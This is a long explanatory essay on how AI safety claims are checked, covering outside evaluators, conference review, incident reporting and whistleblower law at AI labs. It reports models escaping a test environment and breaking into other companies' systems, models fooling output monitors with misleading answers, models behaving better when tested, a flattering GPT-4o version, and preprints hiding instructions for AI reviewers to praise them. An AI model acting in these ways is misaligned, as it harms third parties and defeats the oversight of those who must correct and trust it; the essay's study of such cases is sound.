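In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-120b, a model that anyone could download and retrain to remove its safeguards. Because OpenAI could not take the model back after release, its researchers did what an attacker might do and retrained it to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They compared the retrained model with the danger thresholds in the company's safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. It did worse than o3, which OpenAI had already placed below its "high" threshold. OpenAI claimed in the system card and in a separate paper that gpt-oss was also below that threshold.

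METR (2025) reviewed this claim much as a journal's referees would have. It assessed the methods and results and made 17 recommendations to OpenAI's researchers and the company's internal Safety Advisory Group. The timing was better than a journal's, because OpenAI could still improve the experiments or hold back the model. But OpenAI decided which kinds of recommendation were in scope, and a nondisclosure agreement required METR to get the company's approval before describing the review in public. METR published its description eleven weeks after the release. Unlike a referee, who reports to an editor with the power to reject the paper, METR reported to the company whose work it was reviewing.

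Readers of a journal article could also have asked for the data. OpenAI had no duty to share its data, and some material about biological weapons would be dangerous to pass on. The team that tried to repeat the cancer experiments found that journals don't always do better in practice.

Replication was possible here because any team with enough chips could retrain the model and try to outdo OpenAI's attackers. Outsiders can't do this with most frontier models. When METR (2026) evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI gave it remote access to the finished model, a version without safeguards and the model's raw reasoning. METR tried to measure the model's time horizon but found that the result depended heavily on its own scoring judgements. An outsider who disagreed with those judgements could not run the version without safeguards and score it differently. OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to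 approve this report too.

OpenAI has supported outside tests of unreleased models since GPT-4 and lets the testers use their own methods. But arrangements vary. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) notes that evaluators often get limited access, information and time. The EU's code of practice calls for "appropriate" access but does not define it.

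### Conference review and AI reviewers

AI researchers publish mainly at conferences such as NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, which review full papers on a fixed schedule. Authors submit by a deadline, a few reviewers score each paper, the authors reply, and a more senior reviewer recommends a decision. At NeurIPS in 2025, the process took about four months.

In 2025 NeurIPS received 21,575 papers for its main track, more than twice as many as in 2020, and needed roughly 20,000 reviewers. Its decisions depend partly on luck. In 2021 the organisers sent 882 papers to two separate committees, which disagreed on 23 per cent of them. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. A conference's decision to accept or reject a paper is therefore modest evidence of whether a safety claim in the paper is sound.

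Conferences have begun to use AI to help with peer review. In a 2025 ICLR experiment, an AI system commented on reviewers' drafts, and 27 per cent of the reviewers who received comments revised their reviews. For its 2026 meeting, AAAI, another large conference, gave each paper a labelled AI review without a score, alongside the human reviews.

Many reviewers had already started using AI without being asked. Pangram Labs, which sells software for detecting AI text, estimated that AI had written 21 per cent of the roughly 76,000 reviews for ICLR's 2026 conference. The company benefits from a high figure, and such software makes mistakes, but even half that rate would be a lot. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei found 17 preprints in which authors had hidden instructions for AI reviewers to praise the paper. ICML later hid its own instructions in the papers it sent out for review for its 2026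 conference. It caught reviewers using AI after they had agreed not to, and rejected nearly 500 papers that those reviewers had submitted.

An AI reviewer can find an inconsistent table or a faulty proof in minutes. But it has no more access than a human reviewer to the private model behind a safety claim, and it may be a product of the company that made the claim. For example, a reviewer might well paste an OpenAI paper into ChatGPT, even though the conference would not let an OpenAI employee referee it.

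### Review by comment

Much alignment research appears first, or only, as posts on LessWrong and the Alignment Forum, where readers can object within hours. Readers did a referee's job when they noticed that Finke's count of safety papers had missed an Anthropic website, and everyone could see both the mistake and the correction. This public checking is closer than anonymous refereeing to Whewell's original plan for signed, published reports.

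But nobody has to comment, and authors don't have to reply, so a dull post with a serious error can go unchallenged, just as a dull preprint can. The commenters also tend to know one another and share assumptions. Navaie discusses an ethnography by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who found that the AI safety community relies heavily on trust and reputation and risks becoming an intellectual monoculture. LessWrong does have a slower check. Each year, users reassess posts that are at least a year old, by which time they can see which claims held up.

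### How to show that something will not happen

Navaie's case for stricter rules rests on the difficulty of showing that a model lacks a dangerous behaviour. A little arithmetic shows how large the difficulty is. Suppose a model passes n independent tests without a failure. The highest failure rate p that is still plausible, at the usual 95 per cent level, satisfies

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

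If a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as 0.3 per cent, or 3,000 failures in a million similar requests. Ruling out a rate above one in a million would take about three million tests without a failure. These estimates assume that the tests resemble real use, but attackers look for cases the tests left out, and a model may behave better when it detects a test.

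Navaie adds that averages are the wrong thing to report when the worst outcome could be catastrophic. Aircraft engineers aim for less than one catastrophic failure in a billion flight hours, but Navaie does not propose a similar number for AI because nobody has the failure statistics to calculate one. Instead, Navaie proposes that claims need stronger evidence when being wrong would do more harm. Exploratory work only has to label its conjectures, list its uncertainties and declare conflicts of interest, while a claim that justifies releasing a model has to satisfy all eight principles below.

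Navaie applied the principles to eight influential papers, including the GPT-4 technical report, and scored each from 0 (absent) to 2 (fully met). The last column gives the average over all eight, calculated from Navaie's figures for four groups of papers.

| Principle | What researchers must do | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Register plans in advance and release code, data and models, with documented exceptions for dangerous material | 0.63 |
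| Full reporting | Publish failures and null results, and declare funding, conflicts and privileged access | 0 |
| Proportionate claims | Claim only as much as the evidence supports | 1.00 |
| Independent verification | Commission a hostile replication of any major safety claim | 0.63 |
| Care of materials | Keep data and models available in stable, numbered versions | 0.38 |
| Institutionalised scepticism | Invite attacks on the result and publish what the attackers find | 0.50 |
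| Uncertainty accounting | Maintain a list of what is unknown, with numbers where possible | 0 |
| Epistemic hygiene | Separate fact from conjecture, and explain what decisions the claim can support | 1.00 |

Navaie writes that independent verification scored near zero in every group, but the figures show that three of the four groups scored between 0.75 and 1. Only full reporting and uncertainty accounting scored zero in every group. The mistake matters because Navaie uses the result to single out verification as a priority. A good referee would catch this sort of mistake from the paper alone.

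Navaie's pilot better supports that priority, since none of its ten other papers cited an independent check. But the 95 per cent interval for the share of alignment papers that cite one runs from 0 to 27.8 per cent, so the true figure could be more than a quarter. The two studies may also disagree less than they seem to. The pilot counted only checks that a paper cited, while a paper could earn partial credit in the audit, for instance by releasing enough material for others to attempt a check.

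Nine of the ten pilot papers discussed their limitations seriously. Four reported worst-case or adversarial results, and all four were about attacks or robustness. None of the papers on training models from human feedback or on interpreting their internal workings did. In the audit, a second coder scored three of the eight papers and agreed with the first on 83 per cent of the scores. Navaie presents the audit as a test of whether the scoring system works, and the samples are too small to support much more.

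A company could follow the eight principles on paper and ignore their purpose. Navaie therefore wants a lottery to choose which major claims an outside team must try to refute, so that a lab cannot avoid checks on its strongest claims by understating their importance. Navaie also concedes that a lab acting alone would bear costs its competitors avoid. Conferences could remove that disadvantage by rejecting papers that do not comply, and funders could set aside 5 to 10 per cent of their safety budgets for attempts to refute claims. A lab that publishes on its own website and funds its own research could ignore both measures.

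### A proposal for NeurIPS

Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues (2026) worked out such a conference rule in detail in *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims*. They argue that AI research has weaker reproducibility standards for the claims that matter more. Anyone can rerun a standard image-recognition test because the code and test data are public. But a claim that outside experts found a model gave no dangerous help with biological weapons may come with a few paragraphs of prose and no protocol, though far more depends on it.

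They also doubt many of the scores. They cite work by Panfilov and colleagues (2025) in which models gave deliberately misleading answers to harmful requests and fooled every monitor that judged the models' outputs. Someone might spot this problem by reading the answers and the scoring rules, but not from a percentage alone.

Under the proposal, authors would list each claim that a frontier model is safe enough or adequately protected, along with the version tested, the test conditions and the uncertainty. By default they would publish everything needed to rerun the test. If publication would be dangerous, a confidential panel of five to seven academics and staff from government AI institutes would examine the material and state publicly whether it was adequate. If the panel could not see the material either, the authors could mention the result as background but not use it to argue that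 a model was safe to release.

In the proposal's invented example, a lab says its model stays below a danger threshold on 2,400 secret prompts, so the panel sees the prompts. The lab also says refusals on a public test rose from 71 to 94 per cent, so it publishes the method. Finally, it says incidents did not escalate over 90 days of use, but it can't share the records, so the paper doesn't use that claim to support any others.

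The plan would start with five questions on the existing author checklist. In the second year, it would add a panel for at most five papers. In the third, it would add public labels and penalties, up to rejection without review for authors who asked for secrecy in bad faith.

Vishwarupe and colleagues answer five objections:

- Dangerous material must stay secret. They reply that medical ethics boards and security researchers already review secret material confidentially.
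- Tests differ from real use. They reply that the required description of the test would at least make the difference visible.
- The panel could leak, or fall under the labs' influence. They would log all access and bar anyone who had worked with the authors in the previous five years. This would help, though it would also exclude many of the few people who understand the work.
- Labs might stop submitting papers. They reply that a lab can always make a narrower claim, and that a refusal to show the evidence even in confidence is itself informative.
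- Labs do not need NeurIPS to influence governments. They reply that labs still want the legitimacy that peer review brings.

The last reply is the least convincing. Labs want that legitimacy for their methods, but they can publish the claims that justify a release in system cards, which no conference reviews. The proposal's example is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which appeared in April 2026 with a technical report, a risk report and evaluations by two British institutes. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this the most cooperative disclosure currently available, yet Anthropic had redacted key sections and outsiders could not reproduce the safety results. A NeurIPS rule would not have applied to any of those documents, though it might help indirectly by giving regulators and customers a standard to demand.

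### What benchmark developers think of benchmarks

A safety benchmark is a fixed set of prompts with a method for scoring the answers. Anyone who can use a model can run the benchmark and compare the result with the developer's, so it seems to offer a way to check a safety claim without seeing the developer's private evidence.

In *Between Rigor and Reality*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) interviewed five people who build such benchmarks, four of whom worked in industry at the time. The interviewees hoped their work would let people compare models and hold companies to account, but most did not know whether anyone used it. One team had put its benchmark online and presented it at a conference, and still could not tell whether any developer had adopted it.

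The volunteers in industry based their own safety decisions on internal attacks, user records and user feedback rather than published benchmarks. One thought companies often publicised benchmarks "as a part of PR campaign", and another feared that benchmarks gave developers a false sense of safety. If this is typical, outsiders can check the scores that matter least to the people deciding whether to release a model. Five volunteers, most of whom had worked on subjects such as bias and mental health, are not enough to establish that it is typical. Developers who test for weapons or hacking may work differently.

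The interviewees also disagreed about how to handle disagreement among expert judges. One had brought psychiatric experts together for repeated training and discussion because even they struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. Others thought the disagreement was informative, since people in different cultures have different ideas of harm. If they are right, two honest teams could score the same answers differently, and anyone publishing a benchmark would need to report the spread of judgements as well as the average.

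### Who pays and chooses the evaluator

Outside evaluators can examine things a benchmark can't measure, but they need funding and access to the models. Apollo Research charges the companies it tests, so its conflict-of-interest rules matter. It has rules on fees and on staff with a financial interest, and it takes no grants or investments from those companies outside its testing contracts. It also turns down work that would misrepresent its findings.

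These rules work well against bribes for a particular result, but less well against the wish for another contract. The accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned about $52 million from Enron in 2000, roughly half of it for consulting, and approved accounts that were badly misleading. An AI evaluator has only a handful of possible clients, so losing one would hurt it financially. METR avoids this dependence by taking no money from AI companies, but a lab could still withdraw METR's access to its models.

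Anthropic is paying the consultancy Accenture to place evaluators inside the company. When it announced this, it also said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*. If every lab paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the evaluators, evaluators would not lose their next job for writing a harsh report.

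Ties other than money also attract suspicion. Curi's *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (2026) reports that critics have attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a movement in which many members worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Universalism requires critics to judge the evaluators' work on its merits. But such ties could affect which dangers an evaluator looks for, which is a reason to use evaluators with different views.

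Governments could supply both the money and the independence, but politicians can interfere. Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time* cites Wall Street Journal sources who said that in June 2026 Trump administration officials told the US government's testers, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, to pause public reports on the models they reviewed. A government that can't legally compel testing also depends on companies' goodwill. In September 2026, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British institute.

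Competing labs have the skill to test one another's models and a strong incentive to find faults. OpenAI and Anthropic tested some of each other's released models in the summer of 2025 and published the results. The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* reported in September 2026 that they had at one point neared a deal on such tests. Such an arrangement would resemble CERN's use of two competing teams. But two companies with similar interests could agree to be gentle with each other, so a third party should be free to see the full results.

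### Evaluators inside the lab and the dispute over publication

In September 2026 Anthropic pledged to let independent evaluators work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised the same on 12 September. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI spoke of "editorial independence".

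A month later, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) cited two unnamed people familiar with the talks in reporting that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The labs feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to competitors. They discussed having employees watch evaluators work and barring evaluators from working at two labs at once. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), Anthropic acknowledged that it approved reports from new evaluators, and OpenAI defended cuts that protected confidential information.

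The fear of leaks is reasonable, since a few details about how a lab trains its models could be worth a great deal to a competitor. But the same details may explain why a model is dangerous. If an evaluator finds that training with a particular reward led the model to hide its mistakes, that reward is both the main evidence and a trade secret. Another person who knew of past dealings with the labs told Reuters that this overlap can lead to arguments and redactions.

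OpenAI announced its first agreements on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will look for misbehaviour in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error. Goodfire, a company that studies what happens inside models, will monitor training, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, by the research group Transluce, describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment tests on the company's premises. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six from Apollo will spend four months there examining whether models try to subvert human control and whether anyone would notice.

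Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's publication terms. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but it may not ask for a removal simply because the conclusion is unfavourable. Apollo may tell readers how the removals weaken its case. It may publish what OpenAI employees say in conversation only if it can establish the fact independently or OpenAI formally confirms it. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may report the refusal.

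These terms are better than the ones METR had for GPT-5.6 Sol, when OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the whole post. Readers must still rely on witnesses, as Boyle's readers did because they could not use his air-pump. A reader may learn that Apollo found evidence of subversion and that OpenAI removed the evidence. How much the reader believes this will depend on Apollo's reputation and on who chose and paid Apollo.

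Access is the weaker part of the arrangement. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of evaluators but thought the pilot fell well short of Altman's promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also described it as much more restrictive than promised. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that by 4 December Apollo had said OpenAI had narrowed the project, possibly so far that Apollo could not answer its main questions. Apollo could at least say so publicly, which an evaluator under an ordinary nondisclosure agreement might not have been able to do.

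### Reporting what went wrong

A single incident can refute a safety claim that thousands of passed tests could not prove. On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that some of its models had escaped from a closed test environment through an unknown software flaw and broken into the systems of at least one other company. Not For Private Gain (2026), which campaigned against OpenAI's restructuring, traces the problem to about two months earlier, when models in training found a way to reach the internet without permission. If outside researchers had heard about that first breach in May, they could have looked for the same weakness elsewhere.

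Independent evaluators have incidents too, and they also have a duty to admit their failures. On 3 August the UK's AI Security Institute told OpenAI that models from OpenAI and another lab had gone beyond the limits of a hacking test that began on 25 July. OpenAI disclosed this and said it would establish clearer procedures for reporting such events.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, turns part of that duty into law. A developer of frontier models has 15 days after discovering a "critical safety incident" to tell the state's Office of Emergency Services, and 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The definition covers four situations:

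- Someone steals, alters or gains access to a model's weights without permission, and this leads to death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls, outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour, in a way that reveals a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

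These are high thresholds. If an escape like the one OpenAI disclosed in July injured nobody and did no catastrophic damage, it would count only if the models had also deceived the company in that way. The EU's code of practice is broader. Its signatories commit to reporting a serious cybersecurity breach within five days. Scientists may learn little even from the incidents reported to California, because the state keeps the reports confidential and will publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027. Aviation has a more useful model. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential reports of mistakes and near misses from pilots and others, removed the names and let researchers search the results.

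California's SB 53 forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, which is perhaps the closest American law comes to Merton's norm of disinterestedness. Large developers must publish their safety policies and, with each new model, a summary of their risk assessments, including any role outside evaluators played. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is trivial for a company worth hundreds of billions, so the publicity would probably hurt more. The law also protects some employees who report dangers, and evidence from insiders may be the only way the state learns of an incident that a company has kept secret.

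### Which checks take time

Slow publication helps few of these checks. Some of them require a delay, but the company should delay the model's release and can publish the system card as early as it likes.

| Check | What the checker needs | Should it come before release? |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the argument and the figures | The published report | It can follow |
| Reviewing the design of a test | The full protocol, and a developer willing to change it | Yes, and it may take only days or weeks |
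| Rerunning a test | The same version of the model, the prompts and the scoring rules | Yes, if the developer cannot undo the release |
| Searching for failures the developer missed | A version without safeguards, training records and weeks or months | Yes for the gravest risks, with more searching afterwards |
| Studying the effects on users | Records of use over months or years | It can't |
| Investigating an incident | Internal records and a duty to report | It can't |

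How long a company should wait before a release depends on how easily it can reverse it. OpenAI was able to withdraw its flattering version of GPT-4o within days because the model ran on the company's own computers. OpenAI could not have recalled gpt-oss-120b, so METR's advice was much more useful before the release than after. A wrong paper is easier to fix than either release because its authors can correct or retract it.

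Journals provided an editor who could reject a paper, and speed alone does not remove that check. AI labs now have outside reviewers, some of them very good, but the lab still decides what they may see, how much of their report to publish and whether to release the model. A regulator or an independent body funded by all the labs could take over the first two decisions without slowing anyone's research.

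A lab may replace a model before an outside team has finished studying it, which makes the findings look out of date. The lab can reduce this problem by keeping old versions available to evaluators. Evaluators can also examine parts of the lab's work that last longer than a model. For example, Transluce's six-week review covers OpenAI's alignment tests. If the review finds that the tests miss certain kinds of deception, the finding will apply to every later model that OpenAI puts through them.

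## Who can dissent inside an AI company without tenure?

At an AI company, dissent is safest for researchers who are hard to replace. Other employees depend on their managers' tolerance, their own savings, and whistleblower laws that mostly protect people who report illegal conduct. Much of what worries safety researchers is legal, so these laws often don't protect them when they speak up.

### What tenure protects

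A university can't dismiss a tenured professor for reaching conclusions it dislikes, and it has to prove any other grounds for dismissal. She can still lose a grant, a promotion or her colleagues' respect. Under the terms that American professors and colleges agreed in 1940, a professor facing dismissal gets the charges in writing and may bring an adviser to the hearing. Fellow academics consider the case as well as the governing board. If she is dismissed, the university keeps paying her for at least a year unless the offence involved moral turpitude.

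OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all have their headquarters in California, where employers can normally dismiss people "at will", without notice, a hearing or a stated reason, unless the real reason is illegal. The employee's duty of confidentiality usually continues after the job ends.

Most academics lack tenure too. The American Association of University Professors found that 24 per cent of US academics had it in 2021, down from 39 per cent in 1987. Postdoctoral researchers and doctoral students, who do much of the laboratory work, have none, but they can benefit from working near people who have it. The junior colleagues who suspected Diederik Stapel of inventing data took their evidence to their head of department, who could pass it on without fearing for his job. At an AI company, the senior person who hears such a complaint may be as easy to fire as the person making it.

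### Kokotajlo's shares and the right to warn

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on forecasting and governance at OpenAI, resigned in April 2024 because he no longer trusted the company to behave responsibly. OpenAI asked him to sign a lifelong promise not to criticise it. He refused, even though he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026).

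Vox reported the terms that May. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity, that he had not known about the clause and that it should never have been in the documents. OpenAI then released most former employees from their promises. Altman may well have been right that nobody lost shares, but a company never has to carry out a threat if everyone gives in to it. The number of people who signed and kept quiet would be a better measure of the threat's effect.

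In June 2024 Kokotajlo and twelve other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They asked companies to stop banning criticism about risks and to give staff an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and independent experts. They also asked companies to protect people who went public after those channels had failed, but accepted that companies could guard their trade secrets. OpenAI replied that debate was important and that it already had an anonymous hotline. A hotline is less useful to an employee who disagrees with the people who run the company than to one whose problem is her manager.

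Many of Kokotajlo's colleagues left. OpenAI had employed about 30 people to work on the safety of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can. Fortune (2024) reported that only about 16 remained by August 2024. Kokotajlo said people were "individually giving up" rather than coordinating a protest. Anyone can dissent by resigning, but each resignation leaves the company with one fewer person who understands the evidence and is willing to object.

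Platformer's *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* describes a pattern that predates OpenAI's troubles. Executives support a safety or ethics team, then lose interest and cut its resources. Some members speak out, and the company disbands the team and announces that its work is now everyone's responsibility. One of Platformer's examples is Timnit Gebru, who co-led Google's AI ethics team until December 2020. Managers had told her to withdraw a paper on the risks of large language models or remove its Google authors' names, and she set conditions for staying. Google said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. A university professor would not have needed her employer's permission to submit the paper.

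### Coxon's resignation and the colleagues who agreed

On 8 September 2026, Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that neither the company nor OpenAI, his previous employer, was acting responsibly. He had worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model. His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026).

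Coxon thought the safety work at both companies was inadequate given the pressure they were under, but he did not accuse either of faking it (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He argued that researchers see the dangers but carry on because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop, and that private companies should not make this choice alone.

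He left Anthropic after four months, two months before any of his shares there vested. He told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, that he no longer had anything to gain from raising Anthropic's valuation. He still owned shares in OpenAI, so he could lose money if the public took his warning seriously. His finances make it hard to dismiss him as self-serving, though they are not evidence that his forecast is right. He also said he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to stay ahead, but he feared that it would have to.

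The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track" to get one. Welch (2026) reports in *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* that other current employees also agreed with Coxon in public.

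Anthropic did not immediately comment, but it had recently said it was acting to "prioritize safety over speed when the two are in tension". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, later said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed, and published a plan under which the company would keep building. *I Agree With Jacob* (paddo, 2026) concludes from this that the two men had never disagreed about the facts.

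Few tenured professors have criticised their universities as bluntly as Hubinger criticised Anthropic. But the company could tolerate this fairly easily, because its leaders have warned of the same danger for years and neither Hubinger nor Coxon disclosed a secret. Anthropic would find it harder to tolerate an employee who published a test result it wanted to withhold.

### OpenAI's three dismissals

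On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three employees who worked on safety. Tomek Korbak had been the technical contact for METR when it investigated how OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Mikita Balesni had also worked on that investigation. Jasmine Wang, a programme manager, had co-led OpenAI's work on safety cases. All three had regularly posted about AI safety in the preceding weeks, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info* (2026).

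OpenAI said the three safety team members it fired had mishandled sensitive information by not following its procedures. The company told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details (*Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026). It also said that all three had broken its policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator (NPR, *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). An unnamed research leader told staff in a memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

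The three gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. It covers each case separately:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him it was dismissing him for the way he had communicated with METR, which was part of his job. The company was still writing the rules for the Hugging Face investigation as it went along, and he said he had tried to follow them.
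- Balesni had been seeking an agreement between companies to keep their models' written reasoning readable, so that people could monitor it for signs of misbehaviour. He said senior managers supported this, and that he removed sensitive details before sharing documents. He said OpenAI told him he had been speaking too much to outside safety organisations.
- Wang said OpenAI dismissed her for opening an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it. When she opened a sensitive message by accident, she said, she told the executive within minutes.

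Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. A university might also dismiss someone for deliberately reading a colleague's confidential email, and OpenAI may have evidence it can't publish without exposing secrets. But OpenAI could have left less doubt by handling the cases differently. In a post on X that Forlini quotes, Korbak wrote that OpenAI's head of safety told him in a meeting that the company no longer trusted him, and that a security guard then took his badge and walked him out. He said he got nothing in writing. Under the 1940 terms for professors, he would have known the charge and could have shown at a hearing what his managers had told him about dealing with METR.

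An AI company could offer such a hearing without giving anyone a job for life. The panel could read confidential messages in private, as long as its members did not report to the managers who wanted the dismissal. If the charges were true, a hearing would also benefit OpenAI, because its staff would have better grounds to believe them.

OpenAI had faced a related accusation in January, when it dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said that she had discriminated against a male employee and that her dismissal had nothing to do with her objections. She denied discriminating against him. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody in her position could prove retaliation. A company that dismisses a critic for real misconduct will also struggle to convince anyone that misconduct was the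 reason.

In *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, Koch and two co-authors (2026) use the October dismissals to argue against self-regulation. Two days before the news broke, OpenAI's president signed a White House accord that included a promise to work with an independent evaluator. They write that OpenAI promised to share information with evaluators and then reportedly dismissed people for sharing it. They help whistleblowers professionally and give the employees' account more weight than OpenAI's. The timing looks bad for OpenAI, but it does not prove that the charges were a pretext.

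The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR. OpenAI kept working with METR, which was among the embedded evaluators it announced in November, but Apollo Research has since complained that OpenAI narrowed its access. The effect on the remaining staff is harder to observe, because nobody records the messages that employees decide not to send to evaluators. The three asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would protect the company's secrets as well as its staff. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations.

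### Google DeepMind's lifelong clause

Google DeepMind's contracts forbid staff to disparage the company, even after they leave. The Washington Post reported on 3 November 2026 that employees were petitioning managers to remove the clause. Wilkins (2026) reports in *Google Staffers Say They're Being Silenced From Telling the Public the Truth* that dozens had joined an internal discussion of the clause and that some compared it to George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

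Google told the Post that it had always encouraged open dialogue about safety and did not plan to enforce the clause against people who had left. It had started leaving the clause out of new contracts but had not changed old ones, according to The A.V. Club's *NDA-bound Google researchers want freedom to publicly discuss AI risks*. One employee concluded that if Google couldn't enforce the clause, its purpose was "to basically intimidate people".

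Sofia Liguori was a research engineer at DeepMind in London, where she worked on using AI to make electricity grids more efficient. She objected to Project Nimbus, a $1.2 billion contract under which Google and Amazon provide cloud computing to Israel. *The Google Whistleblower Taking on Big Tech Over Its Role in Gaza* (Breese, 2026) reports that a senior manager refused her request to discuss Nimbus in a team meeting. Liguori said that when she shared news articles containing the word "genocide" on internal channels, the company deleted them for "aggressive language". Google has said that its work with Israel is not aimed at highly sensitive or classified military workloads.

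Liguori resigned on 20 October 2026 and criticised the company publicly. In early November a Google executive told UK staff that the company would not enforce the clause against leavers. Liguori told Breese that she had always been prepared to lose her job, but "being sued by Google is different". Tenure would not have removed that fear, because it does not protect a scientist's savings from a lawsuit. For someone ready to leave, the contract's terms may matter more than job security.

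Google's promise is also weaker than the written releases OpenAI gave former staff in 2024. A later executive could change the policy, and current employees get little from it. If Google does not intend to use the clause, it would lose nothing by deleting it from every contract.

### Why whistleblower law misses legal risks

Whistleblower laws in the United States mostly grew out of particular scandals. For example, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects employees of listed companies who report fraud against shareholders, after the accounting fraud at Enron. Under laws like this, an employee who loses her job has to show that she reasonably believed her employer was breaking certain rules.

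An AI researcher who thinks her company is doing something dangerous often has no legal violation to report. Suppose she thinks that a new training method makes a model's reasoning impossible to monitor. No law requires the reasoning to be readable, so using the method may not be a violation. Sayidali and colleagues give the example of an employee who had foreseen that one of OpenAI's models could escape its test environment and reach Hugging Face. It is unclear whether US law would have protected that employee for warning the government.

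US federal employees have legal protection when they report a "substantial and specific danger" to public health or safety, even if nobody has broken a law, and courts have not required them to wait for a catastrophe before reporting. That protection does not extend to employees of private companies, and state laws vary.

AI companies may come under some of the older laws as they grow. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to list their shares in 2026. Once a company is listed, an employee who believes it is deceiving investors about a model's safety can report this under Sarbanes-Oxley. But a company does not deceive investors if it describes a risk honestly and then takes it.

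### Whom California's SB 53 protects

California's SB 53 protects some warnings about conduct that is legal. It covers employees whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, which is a risk that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. They can report it to the state's attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to investigate. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel and tell anyone who uses it, every month, what they have done about the report.

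Winshell (2025) objects in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened the safeguards critics had wanted. An earlier draft covered contractors and unpaid advisers. The final definition would probably also exclude Coxon, who worked on pretraining, even though a pretraining researcher may be the first to notice that a model has become dangerous.

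Sayidali and colleagues object to the 50-person threshold. It is high, but SB 53 also protects safety staff who report a breach of SB 53 itself. A large developer breaks the law if it ignores its own published safety policy, so a safety employee who knows that her company skipped a promised test can report this without estimating how many people might die. Other employees in California can report such a breach to the government under an older state law. Tying these protections to a company's own policy gives it an incentive to promise less, since fewer promises leave employees with fewer breaches to report.

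SB 53 doesn't protect public statements or conversations with outside evaluators. Korbak's job probably made him a protected employee, but the law doesn't list METR as a recipient of protected disclosures.

### The federal bill and European law

Senator Chuck Grassley's AI Whistleblower Protection Act, introduced in May 2025, would extend the "substantial and specific danger" standard to people who work on AI in private companies. It would also stop employers from forcing them to settle disputes in private arbitration. In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, which also cover contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress had passed neither by late August 2026. Sayidali and colleagues thought the amendment had the better chance of reaching a vote, because Congress has to pass the defence bill every year.

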